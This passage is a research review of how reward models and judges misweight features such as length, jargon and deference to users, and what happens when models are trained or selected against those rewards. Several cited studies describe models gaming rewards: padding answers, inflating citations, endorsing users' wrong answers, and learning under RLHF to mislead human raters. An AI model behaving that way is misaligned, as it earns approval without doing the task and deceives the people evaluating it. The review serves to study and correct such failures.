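To trace the preferences, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. Annotators had chosen the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon.

The figures for structure fit the idea that a reward model turns a moderate preference into a nearly constant one. A preference of 65.5% corresponds to a score gap of only 0.64, but if nothing else distinguishes two responses, that gap is enough for the model to pick the structured one every time. It is less clear whether this was a mistake, because people also nearly always chose the structured version when the rest of the answer was the same. In the training data, differences in content probably hid part of their preference.

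For jargon, the reward models' rate (47.5%) is closer to the rate in the training data (54.4%) than to that of the people in the experiment (20.9%). Technical terms in the training data probably tended to come with technical substance, which annotators liked. GPT-4o's rewriting added the terms without the substance. So the models may have learned accurately which responses annotators chose without learning that the substance was the reason.

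People in this study disliked length, while the forecasting raters and the readers of padded peer reviews rewarded it. The difference may come from what each group saw. People in this study saw a short and a long version of the same answer side by side, which makes padding easy to spot. The peer-review readers saw only one version of each review. In most preference data, raters also see two responses at once, but the responses usually differ in content, so a rater can't easily tell which extra words are padding.

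The study uses human preference as its standard, so it measures how far models depart from raters, not from the truth. A reward model that copied every mistake the raters made would get a perfect result. In some disagreements the model might be right, for instance if people rejected a correct technical term.

### When the standard is the correct answer

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions with known answers. In each prompt, the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. The researchers generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

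That could happen because a reward model can't identify the correct answer and relies on the user's, which would be reasonable. Fein and colleagues ruled this out by keeping only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the five models preferred it between 24% and 63% of the time. The models could rank the answers correctly but gave the user's opinion too much weight. Neither study shows how much of this came from raters and how much from the base model.

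### Recovering weights from current models

Cao and colleagues estimated the weights of 21 LLM judges with much the same method as in the linear example, but in reverse. They had the judges compare pairs of responses on 87 attributes, one at a time, and choose the better response overall. They then used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted each judge's overall choices from its attribute judgments. The full dataset had 50,013 pairs.

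When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, so much of their disagreement seems to come from weighting the attributes differently. Each judge's weights were stable, with a reliability of at least 0.91 when Cao and colleagues estimated them from separate halves of the data, but the weights of two different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average. Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions more than correctness, and Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy more than correctness.

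The average has important exceptions, such as factual accuracy. Judges who chose different winners agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, so they differed in how they perceived accuracy as well as in how they weighted it. The study covers prompted judges, not trained reward models. The same regression would work on a reward model's choices, but another model would have to judge the attributes, because most reward models output only a score.

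He and colleagues studied three reward models directly. Given two responses, a language model proposed features that might explain why one scored higher. The researchers then tested each feature by adding it to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A feature passed if adding it raised the score and removing it lowered the score.

GPT-4o's proposals passed both tests 35 to 38% of the time. If each edit had moved the score up or down at random, 25% would have passed. Language models that He and colleagues trained on the results of such tests reached 38 to 48%. Some proposals may have failed because the edits were clumsy, but the low rates suggest that reading the responses a reward model prefers is an unreliable way to infer its weights.

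### From forecasting raters to reward models

Karvetski and colleagues did not train a reward model, so any claim about what one would learn from the ACE ratings is an inference. But their regression on reasoning patterns and length predicted both groups' ratings fairly well, so a reward model could probably learn the same preferences easily, including the raters' tendency to overweight length and facts and to neglect extreme confidence.

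This may not fully apply to reward models in practice. The ACE raters scored one text at a time, while most reward models learn from choices between two responses. A large language model could also detect qualities that the sixty patterns miss, including whatever small insight the raters had beyond those patterns. And a reward model already trained on ordinary chat preferences would start with its own feature weights, possibly including the bias against hedging that Fein and colleagues measured.

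The existing data would allow a direct test. The 5,190 rated rationales cover 87 questions, so pairing rationales on the same question would give well over 100,000 comparisons. A researcher could train one reward model to predict which rationale in each pair raters preferred and another to predict which forecast was more accurate. Both models' predictions could then be compared with the outcomes of questions not used in training.

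## What happens when a model is trained or selected on wrongly weighted rewards

Wrong weights can do little harm when an evaluator only predicts which texts are good, but much more when a developer uses the scores to change the texts. In the earlier example with facts (F) and specificity (S), accuracy depended only on S. An evaluator who scored by F alone still achieved 60% of the attainable correlation with accuracy, because the two features correlated at 0.6. But if a developer trains a model to raise that evaluator's score, the model can add facts without making its claims more specific, which raises the score without changing accuracy.

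The 60% figure applies to texts whose writers weren't trying to please this evaluator. An optimiser, any procedure that raises a score by choosing or changing outputs, can break the correlation that made the evaluator useful. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being reliable once someone optimises for it. How much the correlation weakens depends on the optimiser.

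### Choosing the best of sixteen

Developers often use best-of-n selection, in which a model writes several answers and they keep the one with the highest score. This is a fairly mild way to optimize for the score because it only chooses among answers the model would write anyway.

Suppose the scores and another quantity are jointly normal and correlate at $r$. A text whose score is $z$ standard deviations above average is expected to be $rz$ standard deviations above average on that quantity. The highest of 16 random scores is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is $1.77r$ standard deviations. The table shows this gain for the correlations from the ACE tournament. Its last column gives the chance that the selected text exceeds a randomly drawn one on the other quantity.

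| Selected by | Quantity | $r$ | Gain in standard deviations | Exceeds a random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human rating | Accuracy | 0.07 | 0.12 | 53% |
| Average human rating | Length | 0.62 | 1.10 | 80% |
| EQM composite | Accuracy | 0.23 | 0.41 | 61% |

Picking the best of 16 rationales by human rating therefore yields a much longer text and a forecast hardly better than one picked at random. With 1,000 candidates, accuracy would rise by 0.23 standard deviations and length by 2.01. Under these assumptions, choosing from more candidates never lowers accuracy, but length increases by about nine standard deviations for each one gained in accuracy.

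The F-only evaluator does much better. Choosing the best of 16 by F raises F by 1.77 and S by 1.06, which improves accuracy by 0.32. Choosing by S would have improved accuracy by 0.53, so the evaluator still achieves 60% of the attainable gain.

The figures for accuracy are probably too high. Both the ratings and the composite were better at identifying bad forecasts than at ranking good ones, so choosing the top-scoring forecast improves accuracy less than a linear relationship would predict. Karvetski and colleagues also took the first thirty forecasts on each question, kept the ten or twenty with the highest scores, and combined them by mean or median. Ranking by the composite did little to improve the combined forecast, although the composite had been the best predictor of single forecasts in this comparison. Ranking forecasters by their past accuracy helped most. Combining forecasts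 already dilutes the worst ones, so the composite had less room to help here than it would in picking a single forecast.

The calculation also treats the candidates as independent draws from the whole tournament. Sixteen answers from one model to one question would probably differ less, and the correlations among them could be different.

### Changing the features directly

Training can raise one feature and leave the others alone. Let $w$ be the true weights, meaning how much accuracy changes when a text gains one standard deviation of each feature, and let $v$ be the weights in the reward. Suppose training can move the features by a fixed total distance, in any direction. The reward rises fastest when the features move in proportion to $v$, while accuracy would rise fastest in proportion to $w$. The share of the attainable gain is therefore the cosine of the angle between them:

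$$\frac{\text{accuracy gained by following } v}{\text{accuracy gained by following } w} = \frac{w \cdot v}{\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

This example uses three features, in the order length, facts and extreme confidence, with invented weights that roughly follow the ACE pattern. The true weights are (0, 0.3, −0.9) and the reward's are (0.7, 0.6, 0). One unit of training on this reward raises length by 0.76 standard deviations and facts by 0.65, and leaves extreme confidence unchanged. Accuracy therefore rises by 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.20. One unit of training in the best direction, which mostly reduces extreme confidence, would have raised it by 0.95, so the reward achieves a 0.21 share of the possible gain.

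The same reward looks much better as a predictor. If length and facts correlate at 0.6 in ordinary texts, and extreme confidence correlates at −0.3 with both, the matching index $G$ is 0.55. Long, factual texts would tend to avoid extreme confidence, so a reward that ignores confidence would still favour the right texts. But when a model pads its answers and adds facts, this doesn't in itself make the answers less confident.

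A small change in the true weights can remove even the 0.21. If length slightly harms accuracy, with a true weight of −0.3, the cosine is −0.03, and the padding lowers accuracy slightly more than the facts raise it.

These figures assume that the true weights are causal, but the ACE weights are only correlations, so the gain of 0.95 may not be attainable. Achieving it would also require training to change how the model reasons about the question, not only how it writes.

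The calculation also wrongly assumes that all features are equally easy to change. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for case citations, legal jargon and length. In standardised units, citations had a weight of 1.0, jargon 0.7 and length 0.3. Yet length grew the most, by 1.84 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 for jargon and 0.56 for citations. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that training makes surface features like these more common because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. If so, the cosine makes a reward that favours length look better than it is.

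### How a gain turns into a loss

With fixed weights and no limit on how far each feature can increase, accuracy changes at a constant rate throughout training. In practice, accuracy often rises and then falls while the reward keeps rising, a pattern known as over-optimisation. This can happen when the useful feature reaches its limit before the others.

Suppose length has a true weight of −0.1 and the other weights are as before. Each unit of training then raises accuracy by 0.12, because the added facts more than offset the padding. After two units, facts have risen by 1.3 standard deviations. Suppose the model then has no more relevant facts to add. The reward still increases with length, but each further standard deviation of length lowers accuracy by 0.1, so about 2.4 of them erase the whole gain.

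Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a general version of this argument in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They treat training as movement through the set of behaviours open to an agent, a shape with flat sides and corners. If the angle between the true and the proxy reward is below 90 degrees, the true reward almost always rises at first. When the path reaches a side, it has to turn and follow that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward. In small simulated environments with randomly generated pairs of rewards, this over-optimisation was common but not the usual result, with the true reward rising and then falling in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

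A rare kind of output can have the same effect. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits the reward for an answer into a true part $q$, the probability that the answer is acceptable, and a spurious part $s$:

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

Training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model, which is the model before this training. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The optimal model multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. A smaller $\lambda$ therefore lets the reward change the model more.

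In Gans's example, a model can give three answers, and $\alpha$ is 0.6.

| Answer | Original probability | True acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Among the base model's answers, the reward correlates with acceptability at 0.88, so it would look good to a developer who checked it on ordinary outputs. But the worst answer, answer 3, has the highest reward. Average acceptability starts at 0.743. As $\lambda$ falls, training first moves probability from answer 2 to answer 1, and average acceptability peaks at about 0.86, near $\lambda$ = 0.035. As $\lambda$ falls further, probability moves to answer 3, and average acceptability drops to 0.55 at $\lambda$ = 0.005 and approaches 0.4.

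Selection follows the same pattern here. Expected acceptability falls from 0.84 for the best of 4 to 0.76 for the best of 16 and 0.54 for the best of 64, because more draws make answer 3 more likely to appear. The calculation with normal distributions did not show this decline because it was based on the assumption that the correlation holds even at the extremes.

A small angle between the rewards doesn't rule out a bad result either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that must pass through an intermediate state with a slightly negative reward to reach a valuable goal, and can reach the goal only rarely. If the reward used for training gives the intermediate state even a little credit for leading to the goal, the agent can maximize that reward by staying there forever, which is the worst possible outcome by the true reward.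 Collecting facts is likewise a means to an accurate forecast, though the paper doesn't discuss this kind of reasoning. Marklund and colleagues' example has only three states, and they chose it to be sensitive to this error.

### Misweighting and other wrong rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes misweighting from two other errors. Suppose a city wants short commutes and, to save fuel, little acceleration. A reward that counts both but gives acceleration too little weight is misweighted. One that replaces commute time with average speed has the wrong ontology, because it uses a different quantity for the same concept. One that measures traffic on the highways but not the side streets has the wrong scope.

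Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine wrong rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, an Atari game and insulin dosing. They tested whether agents with larger neural networks earned less of the true reward. This happened with one of the four misweighted rewards, three of the four with the wrong ontology and the only one with the wrong scope.

In one traffic simulation, an agent was rewarded for average speed while controlling cars that had to merge onto a highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised average speed, because the cars already on the highway far outnumbered those waiting, but it also raised average commute time. The change was abrupt, as it was in four of the five harmful cases, so it was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

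Increasing other kinds of capability had similar effects. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, better testing data lowered the true reward slightly. In the Atari game, longer training on a misweighted reward first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had done no harm with the same reward. With this case included, misweighting was harmful in two of four cases, though the count depends on how the agent's capability is increased. In most environments, the proxy and true rewards remained positively correlated even where the true reward fell.

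Misweighting looks like the mildest of the three errors, but nine cases are too few to establish that. The ACE ratings may not belong in that category anyway, because raters gave extreme confidence a weight of almost zero, which for an optimiser is the same as leaving it out. Pan and colleagues classify a reward that leaves out the political cost of epidemic restrictions as an error of ontology, and that reward was one of the harmful ones.

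### Training runs that track style and correctness

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent example of a good predictor that made a bad reward in *Unlocking the Critic*. They trained a critic, a network that estimates whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem will be correct. The critic scored a random correct solution above a random incorrect one 96% of the time, or 84% when both were attempts at the same problem. But it was also biased against longer solutions. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, score and length had a correlation of −0.43.

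When Li and colleagues used the raw score of an earlier critic as the reward, the model shortened its solutions by 73% within 100 training steps. Its accuracy had fallen by 17 percentage points at that stage and by 32 after 230 steps. The gap between the average score and the share of correct solutions grew from 0.19 to 0.70 during training. The critic's bias against long solutions had been nearly harmless when it only ranked existing solutions, because the long ones were more often wrong.

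They then trained the model on the final critic's score, corrected for length by different amounts. Before this training, the model solved 21.2% of the problems from the AIME 2026 competition.

| Correction for length | Change in length | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| Slight | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| Moderate | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| Full | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

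Solution length moved in whichever direction the remaining bias favoured, and every run ended below its best accuracy. The run with the full correction had the highest peak, 29.2%, but also the lowest final accuracy. By the end of that run, the model was stating its answer 68 times per solution, up from about 2. Each accuracy figure is noisy because the competition has only 30 problems and the model tried each one eight times. Adjusting for the peak being the best of many evaluations lowers it to 25.7%. But the later decline in that run is too large to be noise alone.

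In the legal experiment by Sahoo and Shenk, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2% after training, mainly because 89% of responses gave no answer in the required form. Average length rose from 107 to 193 words. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and most responses reached the limit of 256 tokens (pieces of words) before getting there. When the model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, but only about 35 responses contained an answer. The experiment shows that a model will inflate the features it is rewarded for, and that this can crowd out the useful part of a response. It doesn't show that the legal reasoning got worse, and it covers a single training run.

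More realistic rewards can also fail this way. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes models trained on answers scored against detailed grading rubrics. In the medical experiment, the training score and an independent score rose together until about step 240, when the independent score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the training score climbed to 72%, and by step 600 the model was worse than at step 240. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the independent score fell 22 points from its peak.

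Human raters can be misled too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raised people's approval of a model's answers without necessarily making the answers more correct. People also accepted wrong answers more often after the training. When the researchers trained with a better reward, correctness improved and the model misled people much less, which suggests that the reward caused the problem, not the training method.

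Answers can grow longer during training even when the reward doesn't overweight length. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a very large reasoning model, found that answers kept growing even on simple questions the model already got right on the first attempt. The researchers attribute this partly to a training loss that implicitly gave longer answers more credit. The extra length is sometimes unnecessary. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training doubled the average answer from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescaled rewards by length raised the score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens.

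### Training, selection and prompts compared

Developers can also optimise a prompt by repeatedly editing a model's instructions and keeping the edits that raise a judge's score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system that looked for defects. One edit raised the share of the system's explanations that a judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

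Wahi shows with an exact calculation that training, selection and prompt editing cannot be ranked by risk in general, even though training can change a model the most. The model in the calculation has five possible outputs, with an average true reward of 0.31. In one version, the proxy gives its highest scores to two rare, poor outputs. With a stand-in for training, the true reward rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. With selection, it rises to 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 as the number of candidates grows. With a stand-in for prompt editing, which can shift the outputs only in a limited way, it ends at 0.60.

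In the other version, the proxy overrates the most common output, which is worthless. All three methods then lower the true reward from the start, and the limited prompt edits bring it down to 0.04. A method that can't move a model far is safe only if the proxy's errors are far from the model's starting behavior. Real prompts don't shift probabilities as neatly as Wahi's formula does, so these figures illustrate the argument rather than measure any actual method.

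### When the damage stays small

Optimising weakly against a flawed reward often captures most of the benefit before the damage begins. How much optimisation is too much depends on how wrong the reward is. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a model against an LLM judge and keeping the version from step 20 to limit drift, although later versions scored higher with the judge. The step 20 version gained 13.2 points on a programming benchmark and 8.8 on a general knowledge test, but got worse at some other things. The same developers also tried rewarding the shortest chain of reasoning, and the model stopped reasoning altogether.

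Knowing when to stop training is harder. In *Rubric Dropout*, the training score did not show that quality peaked at step 240. A developer needs an independent measure of quality to find the peak, but for many tasks developers use a proxy reward because no such measure exists.

A penalty for leaving the base model also limits the damage, and the linear example shows how. If the features are jointly normal in the base model's outputs, with correlations $\Sigma$, training with Gans's penalty shifts their averages by $\Sigma v/\lambda$. With a reward for F alone, F rises by $1/\lambda$ and S by $0.6/\lambda$. S rises because the cheapest way to move towards factual texts, measured in KL divergence, is to produce more of the factual texts that the model already writes, and those tend to be specific. The share of the attainable gain is then

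$$\frac{w^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}}$$

which is $G$. In the example with three features, it would be 0.55 instead of the cosine of 0.21. So the penalty lets a developer keep the benefit of the natural correlations, at least near the base model. Li and colleagues trained without any such penalty, which may be one reason why length could run so far from accuracy.

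The protection is limited, however. Wahi shows that if the proxy's error can vary over a range of width $M$, optimisation can increase the average error by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$, where $d$ is the KL divergence from the base model. At a divergence of 0.02, this bound is a tenth of the range. Best-of-16 selection can reach a divergence of 1.84, where the bound is 96% of the range and so guarantees almost nothing. The penalty also does little against errors in outputs that the base model already produces often.

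Wrong weights also matter less if the model can't easily earn the extra reward. Li and colleagues replaced the critic's corrected score with a simple pass or fail. Above the threshold, changing the length earned no further reward, and in their main runs length stayed within 13% of its starting value for over 300 steps.

Some features are hard for a model to increase without doing the work they are meant to indicate. Sahoo and Shenk suggest rewarding only citations that exist in a database of court cases. Their check of whether a citation looked plausible would not have helped, because all 12 case names they extracted from the trained model's answers passed it. One name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times, which they interpret as a memorised pattern. Even with the database check, a model could learn to cite real cases that don't support its answer. To prevent this, the reward would have to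 check what each case says, which is much harder to automate than a database lookup.

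## Ways to correct the weights

Stopping training early or penalising departures from the base model limits the damage from a badly weighted reward, but neither corrects the weights. Correcting them requires finding out what the weights should be and then getting the evaluator to use those values.

### Letting outcomes set the weights

In Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, physicians coded informative features of each slide but combined them badly, and a regression on their codes did better. The EQM method of Karvetski and colleagues also separates detecting features from weighting them. A language model detects the reasoning patterns in a text, and the outcomes of past forecasts determine how much each pattern counts.

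GPT-4o scores the patterns from their definitions, without worked examples or keyword lists. Each rationale takes about 3,000 input tokens and 700 output tokens and costs about 0.7 cents, for a total of about $400 across the ACE rationales. The researchers estimate a total of about $1,000 with Claude Opus 4.7, a much newer model.

A lasso regression then turns the scores into a single number. It chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimise

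$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

where $y_i$ is the accuracy of forecast $i$ relative to the crowd and $x_{ij}$ is its standardised score on pattern $j$. The second term puts a price, $\lambda$, on every unit of weight. If the patterns were uncorrelated, this would move each ordinary regression weight towards zero by $\lambda$ and drop any weight smaller than $\lambda$. With the real, correlated patterns, the weight on Extreme Confidence shrank from −0.024 to −0.019, the weight on Fact Based went from 0.003 to zero, and 19 of the fifty patterns kept some weight. A pattern can lose its weight without being uninformative, if other patterns already supply the same information.

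The researchers divided the 368 questions into five groups and held out each group in turn. Using the other four, they tried a range of values for $\lambda$ on repeated random splits, chose one whose predictions correlated well with accuracy, and fitted the weights. They then scored each rationale in the held-out group with this model, which had been fitted without any rationales for the same question. This matters because if a question resolved "no", everyone who called the event impossible did well, and a model fitted to some of those rationales could learn to reward "impossible" in the others.

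The composite applies the same weights to every text, and those weights should be close to the best linear ones for texts of this kind. Its main limit is that the patterns only weakly predict the accuracy of a single forecast. Boosted decision trees, which can also capture interactions between patterns, raised the correlation with accuracy only from 0.19 to 0.22.

### When a track record is better

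Karvetski and colleagues also compared the composite with other information about forecasters. They fitted the weights on one season of the ACE tournament and tested them on the next, for three pairs of seasons and 990 forecasters. The table gives average correlations with accuracy.

| Indicator | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| EQM composite of the forecast | 0.16 | – |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
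| Size of updates (smaller is better) | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| EQM composite of the forecaster | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Older text-analysis tools, for the forecaster | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |

For a single forecast, the composite was the best indicator, though only by a little. It also contains information that past accuracy may lack. If the two were uncorrelated, combining them could give about 0.21.

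For forecasters, past accuracy clearly worked best. The composite's 0.55 is also somewhat inflated, because in this comparison the researchers multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions that person had answered, and the number of questions was one of the composite's inputs. A forecaster's track record, when available, is therefore the better main guide. The composite is most useful for a newcomer or a one-off memo, because it needs only one written rationale.

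Even then, it works best for rejecting weak forecasts. Discarding the ninth of forecasts with the lowest composite scores would raise the average accuracy of the rest by about 0.01.

### What could go wrong with the fitted score

The scores depend on which patterns appear together in the prompt. When GPT-4o scored each pattern in a separate request, on a random sample of 500 rationales, only 59.6% of its scores matched the original ones. It gave the top score for Forecast and Rationale Misalign to 497 of the rationales and the top score for Forecaster Error to 473, so these scores do little to tell rationales apart. Smaller changes, such as shuffling the patterns, left 82 to 95% of GPT-4o's scores the same. Anyone who adds patterns or changes the scoring model should therefore refit the weights, because the old ones were fitted to scores produced in a different way.

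A list of patterns may also miss things. Spangher and colleagues tested their models on tasks where people had chosen one item from a group. In 13 of 16 tasks, models that read the text directly picked the human choice more often than models limited to written criteria. When the two kinds of model picked different conference papers, reviewers had accepted the pick of the model that read the text directly about twice as often as the other model's. These tasks tested for what people prefer, not what is true, but a list of sixty patterns could easily miss signs of accuracy in the same way.

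Nobody knows how the composite would behave as a training reward, because Karvetski and colleagues tested it only on people who were not trying to score well on it. Its largest positive weight is on Forecast and Rationale Align. A model could score well on this feature by matching the confidence of its wording to its stated probability, which helps the reader but doesn't improve the forecast. The composite also penalises Extreme Confidence (−0.019) and rewards Inevitable or Impossible (0.011), so a model might learn to replace "will not happen" with "is impossible". Whether this raised its score would depend on how well the scoring model recognised both phrases as overconfident. Until someone tests the composite as a training reward, it is safer to use it as a filter.

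### Rubrics with better weights

Developers already train models on lists of scored criteria, which they call rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula. An LLM judge decides whether each criterion $k$ holds ($g_k$ = 1) or not ($g_k$ = 0), and preset weights $w_k$ combine the verdicts, with negative weights for undesirable properties:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

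Suppose a rubric for the two budget forecasts has three criteria: at least three checkable facts, a base rate, and an unhedged prediction. With weights of 3, 1 and −1, the long factual text scores 0.6 and the short hedged one 0.4. With weights of 1, 1 and −3, they score 0.2 and 0.8, even though the judge's verdicts on each criterion are the same. Splitting "quality" into criteria makes the weights visible, but someone still has to choose the right ones.

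*RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to behave safely, uses fixed weights chosen through an ablation study (a comparison of versions with parts changed or removed). Other methods adjust the weights during training. *Focal Reward* (2026) notes that these mostly reweight broad objectives, and that weights on individual criteria are less explored. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes exceptions, including POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts differ across a model's current answers, and DIVA, which weights criteria by the variance of their scores. Such criteria help separate answers, but a criterion such as length can vary a great deal and have nothing to do with accuracy.

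Yazdani and colleagues themselves borrow a model from educational testing. Each answer has an unknown quality $z$, and the chance that it meets criterion $j$ is

$$P_j=\Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_j$ its discrimination. If $b_j$ is 0 and $a_j$ is 2, an answer of quality 0.5 meets the criterion 84% of the time and one of quality −0.5 only 16%. If $a_j$ is 0.5, the figures are 60% and 40%, so the verdict is much less informative. The reward is the quality that best explains all the verdicts together, given a prior centred on average quality. In a closely related version of the model, ranking answers this way is the same as adding up the criteria they meet with $a_j$ as the weights.

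Qwen3.5-4B's answers met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria after training with this reward than after training with preset weights, though each was tried in only one training run. The learned discriminations may account for little of this gain. In a test of predicting one verdict from the others, the model with learned discriminations scored 79.5%, compared with 79.4% when every criterion had the same discrimination (50% would be chance).

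The method has a more serious problem when the goal is accuracy, because it learns discrimination from the judge's own verdicts. A criterion gets a high value when answers that meet it also tend to meet the others. If the judge favours long answers on every criterion, the shared "quality" will partly be length. A criterion that penalises overconfidence might get little weight because the judge's verdicts on it tend to differ from those on the rest, even if it is the best predictor of accuracy. EQMs avoid this because their weights come from outcomes. Rubric weights could also be fitted to outcomes wherever a few thousand answers have known results.

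Better weights also can't correct a judge's errors about whether a response meets a criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) examines whether a judge still gives credit for a criterion after the researchers remove the required evidence from the response. If the judge does, a model can earn the reward for that criterion without meeting it, whatever the criterion's weight.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

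Developers can retrain an existing reward model on edited texts. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the five features on which they had compared reward models with people. They took pairs from the Skywork preference data in which neither response showed the feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, for example by making that response vaguer. The original chosen response remained the preferred one. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

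The models disagreed with the human majority in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

Results for individual features differed widely from the averages. Conflict fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only by 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers attribute both increases to overcorrection, since the models initially had no excess preference for either feature.

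The way the researchers built the pairs makes overcorrection likely. Suppose a reward model scores a response as $q+vf$, where $q$ reflects everything else about the response, $f$ is 1 if the feature is present and $v$ is the feature's weight. In the new pairs, only the rejected response has the feature. If the chosen response is better by $d$ in other respects, the training loss is

$$-\log\sigma(d-v)$$

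which keeps falling as $v$ becomes more negative. Nothing in these pairs signals that the penalty has become large enough, so only the rest of the training data holds it back.

Mirrored pairs, in which only the chosen response has the feature, would add a second term:

$$-\log\sigma(d-v)-\log\sigma(d+v)$$

This is smallest at $v=0$, so a balanced set teaches the model to ignore the feature. That suits padding, but not features that people value. For those, a developer could train on people's actual votes between pairs that differ only in the feature. If people choose the version with the feature a share $p$ of the time, the fitted weight is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. People chose the longer version in 33.7% of the length pairs, which gives a weight of −0.68, and the structured version close to 90% of the time, which gives about 2. Training that always marks structure as a fault pushes the model's weight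 away from that figure.

These weights are right only if the criterion is human preference. If the criterion is forecasting accuracy, both versions score the same, because rewriting a finished rationale doesn't change its stated probability. Balanced pairs then make sense for a reward that will train a model, since they stop the model from increasing its reward by rewording. They would be a mistake for an evaluator that only ranks existing texts, because a feature that can't cause accuracy may still predict it.

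### Adjusting scores for length or style

Correcting the evaluator's scores afterwards takes less work than changing the evaluator. Chatbot Arena has a version of its ranking that controls for style. It fits a regression that predicts users' votes from which models wrote the answers and how the answers differed in length and formatting, then ranks the models by the coefficients estimated for them. The automatic benchmark AlpacaEval also has a version that controls for length.

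The ACE ratings show what this could achieve. They correlated at 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.62 with length, while length correlated with accuracy at −0.03. If we subtract the part of each rating that length predicts, the correlation with accuracy becomes

$$\frac{0.07-0.62\times(-0.03)}{\sqrt{1-0.62^2}}\approx 0.11$$

That is a useful gain for one subtraction, though still only half of the composite's 0.23. Removing length can't make raters notice extreme confidence.

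It worked there because length was uninformative. Suppose instead that people who have studied a question more closely tend to write more, so that length deserves a small weight. Let accuracy depend on specificity, S, with a weight of 0.3 and on length, L, with a weight of 0.1, where S and L correlate at 0.6. Raters score texts by S + 2L, which gives length six times the relative weight it deserves. The table compares this score with three corrections. (All the numbers are invented.)

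| Score | Correlation with accuracy, existing texts | Share of attainable gain in training |
|---|---|---|
| S + 2L, the raters' score | 0.34 | 45% |
| S + L/3, the best weights | 0.37 | 95% |
| S, with no weight on length | 0.36 | 100% |
| S − 0.6L, uncorrelated with length | 0.24 | 86% |

The last row gives the raters' score after subtracting everything that length predicts. Because long texts tend to be specific, the subtraction removes some of the credit for specificity and leaves a penalty on length. The corrected score is much worse at ranking existing texts than the original score, even though the raters' weights were badly wrong.

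The training column uses the cosine from the calculation of what a model gains by following a reward, and assumes that padding a text has no effect on its accuracy. The raters' score now does worst, because a model can easily add length. The same correction can therefore make a ranking worse and a reward better. Even in training, a leftover penalty on length does some harm, because it pushes a model towards shorter answers, as it did in the mathematics experiments by Li and colleagues.

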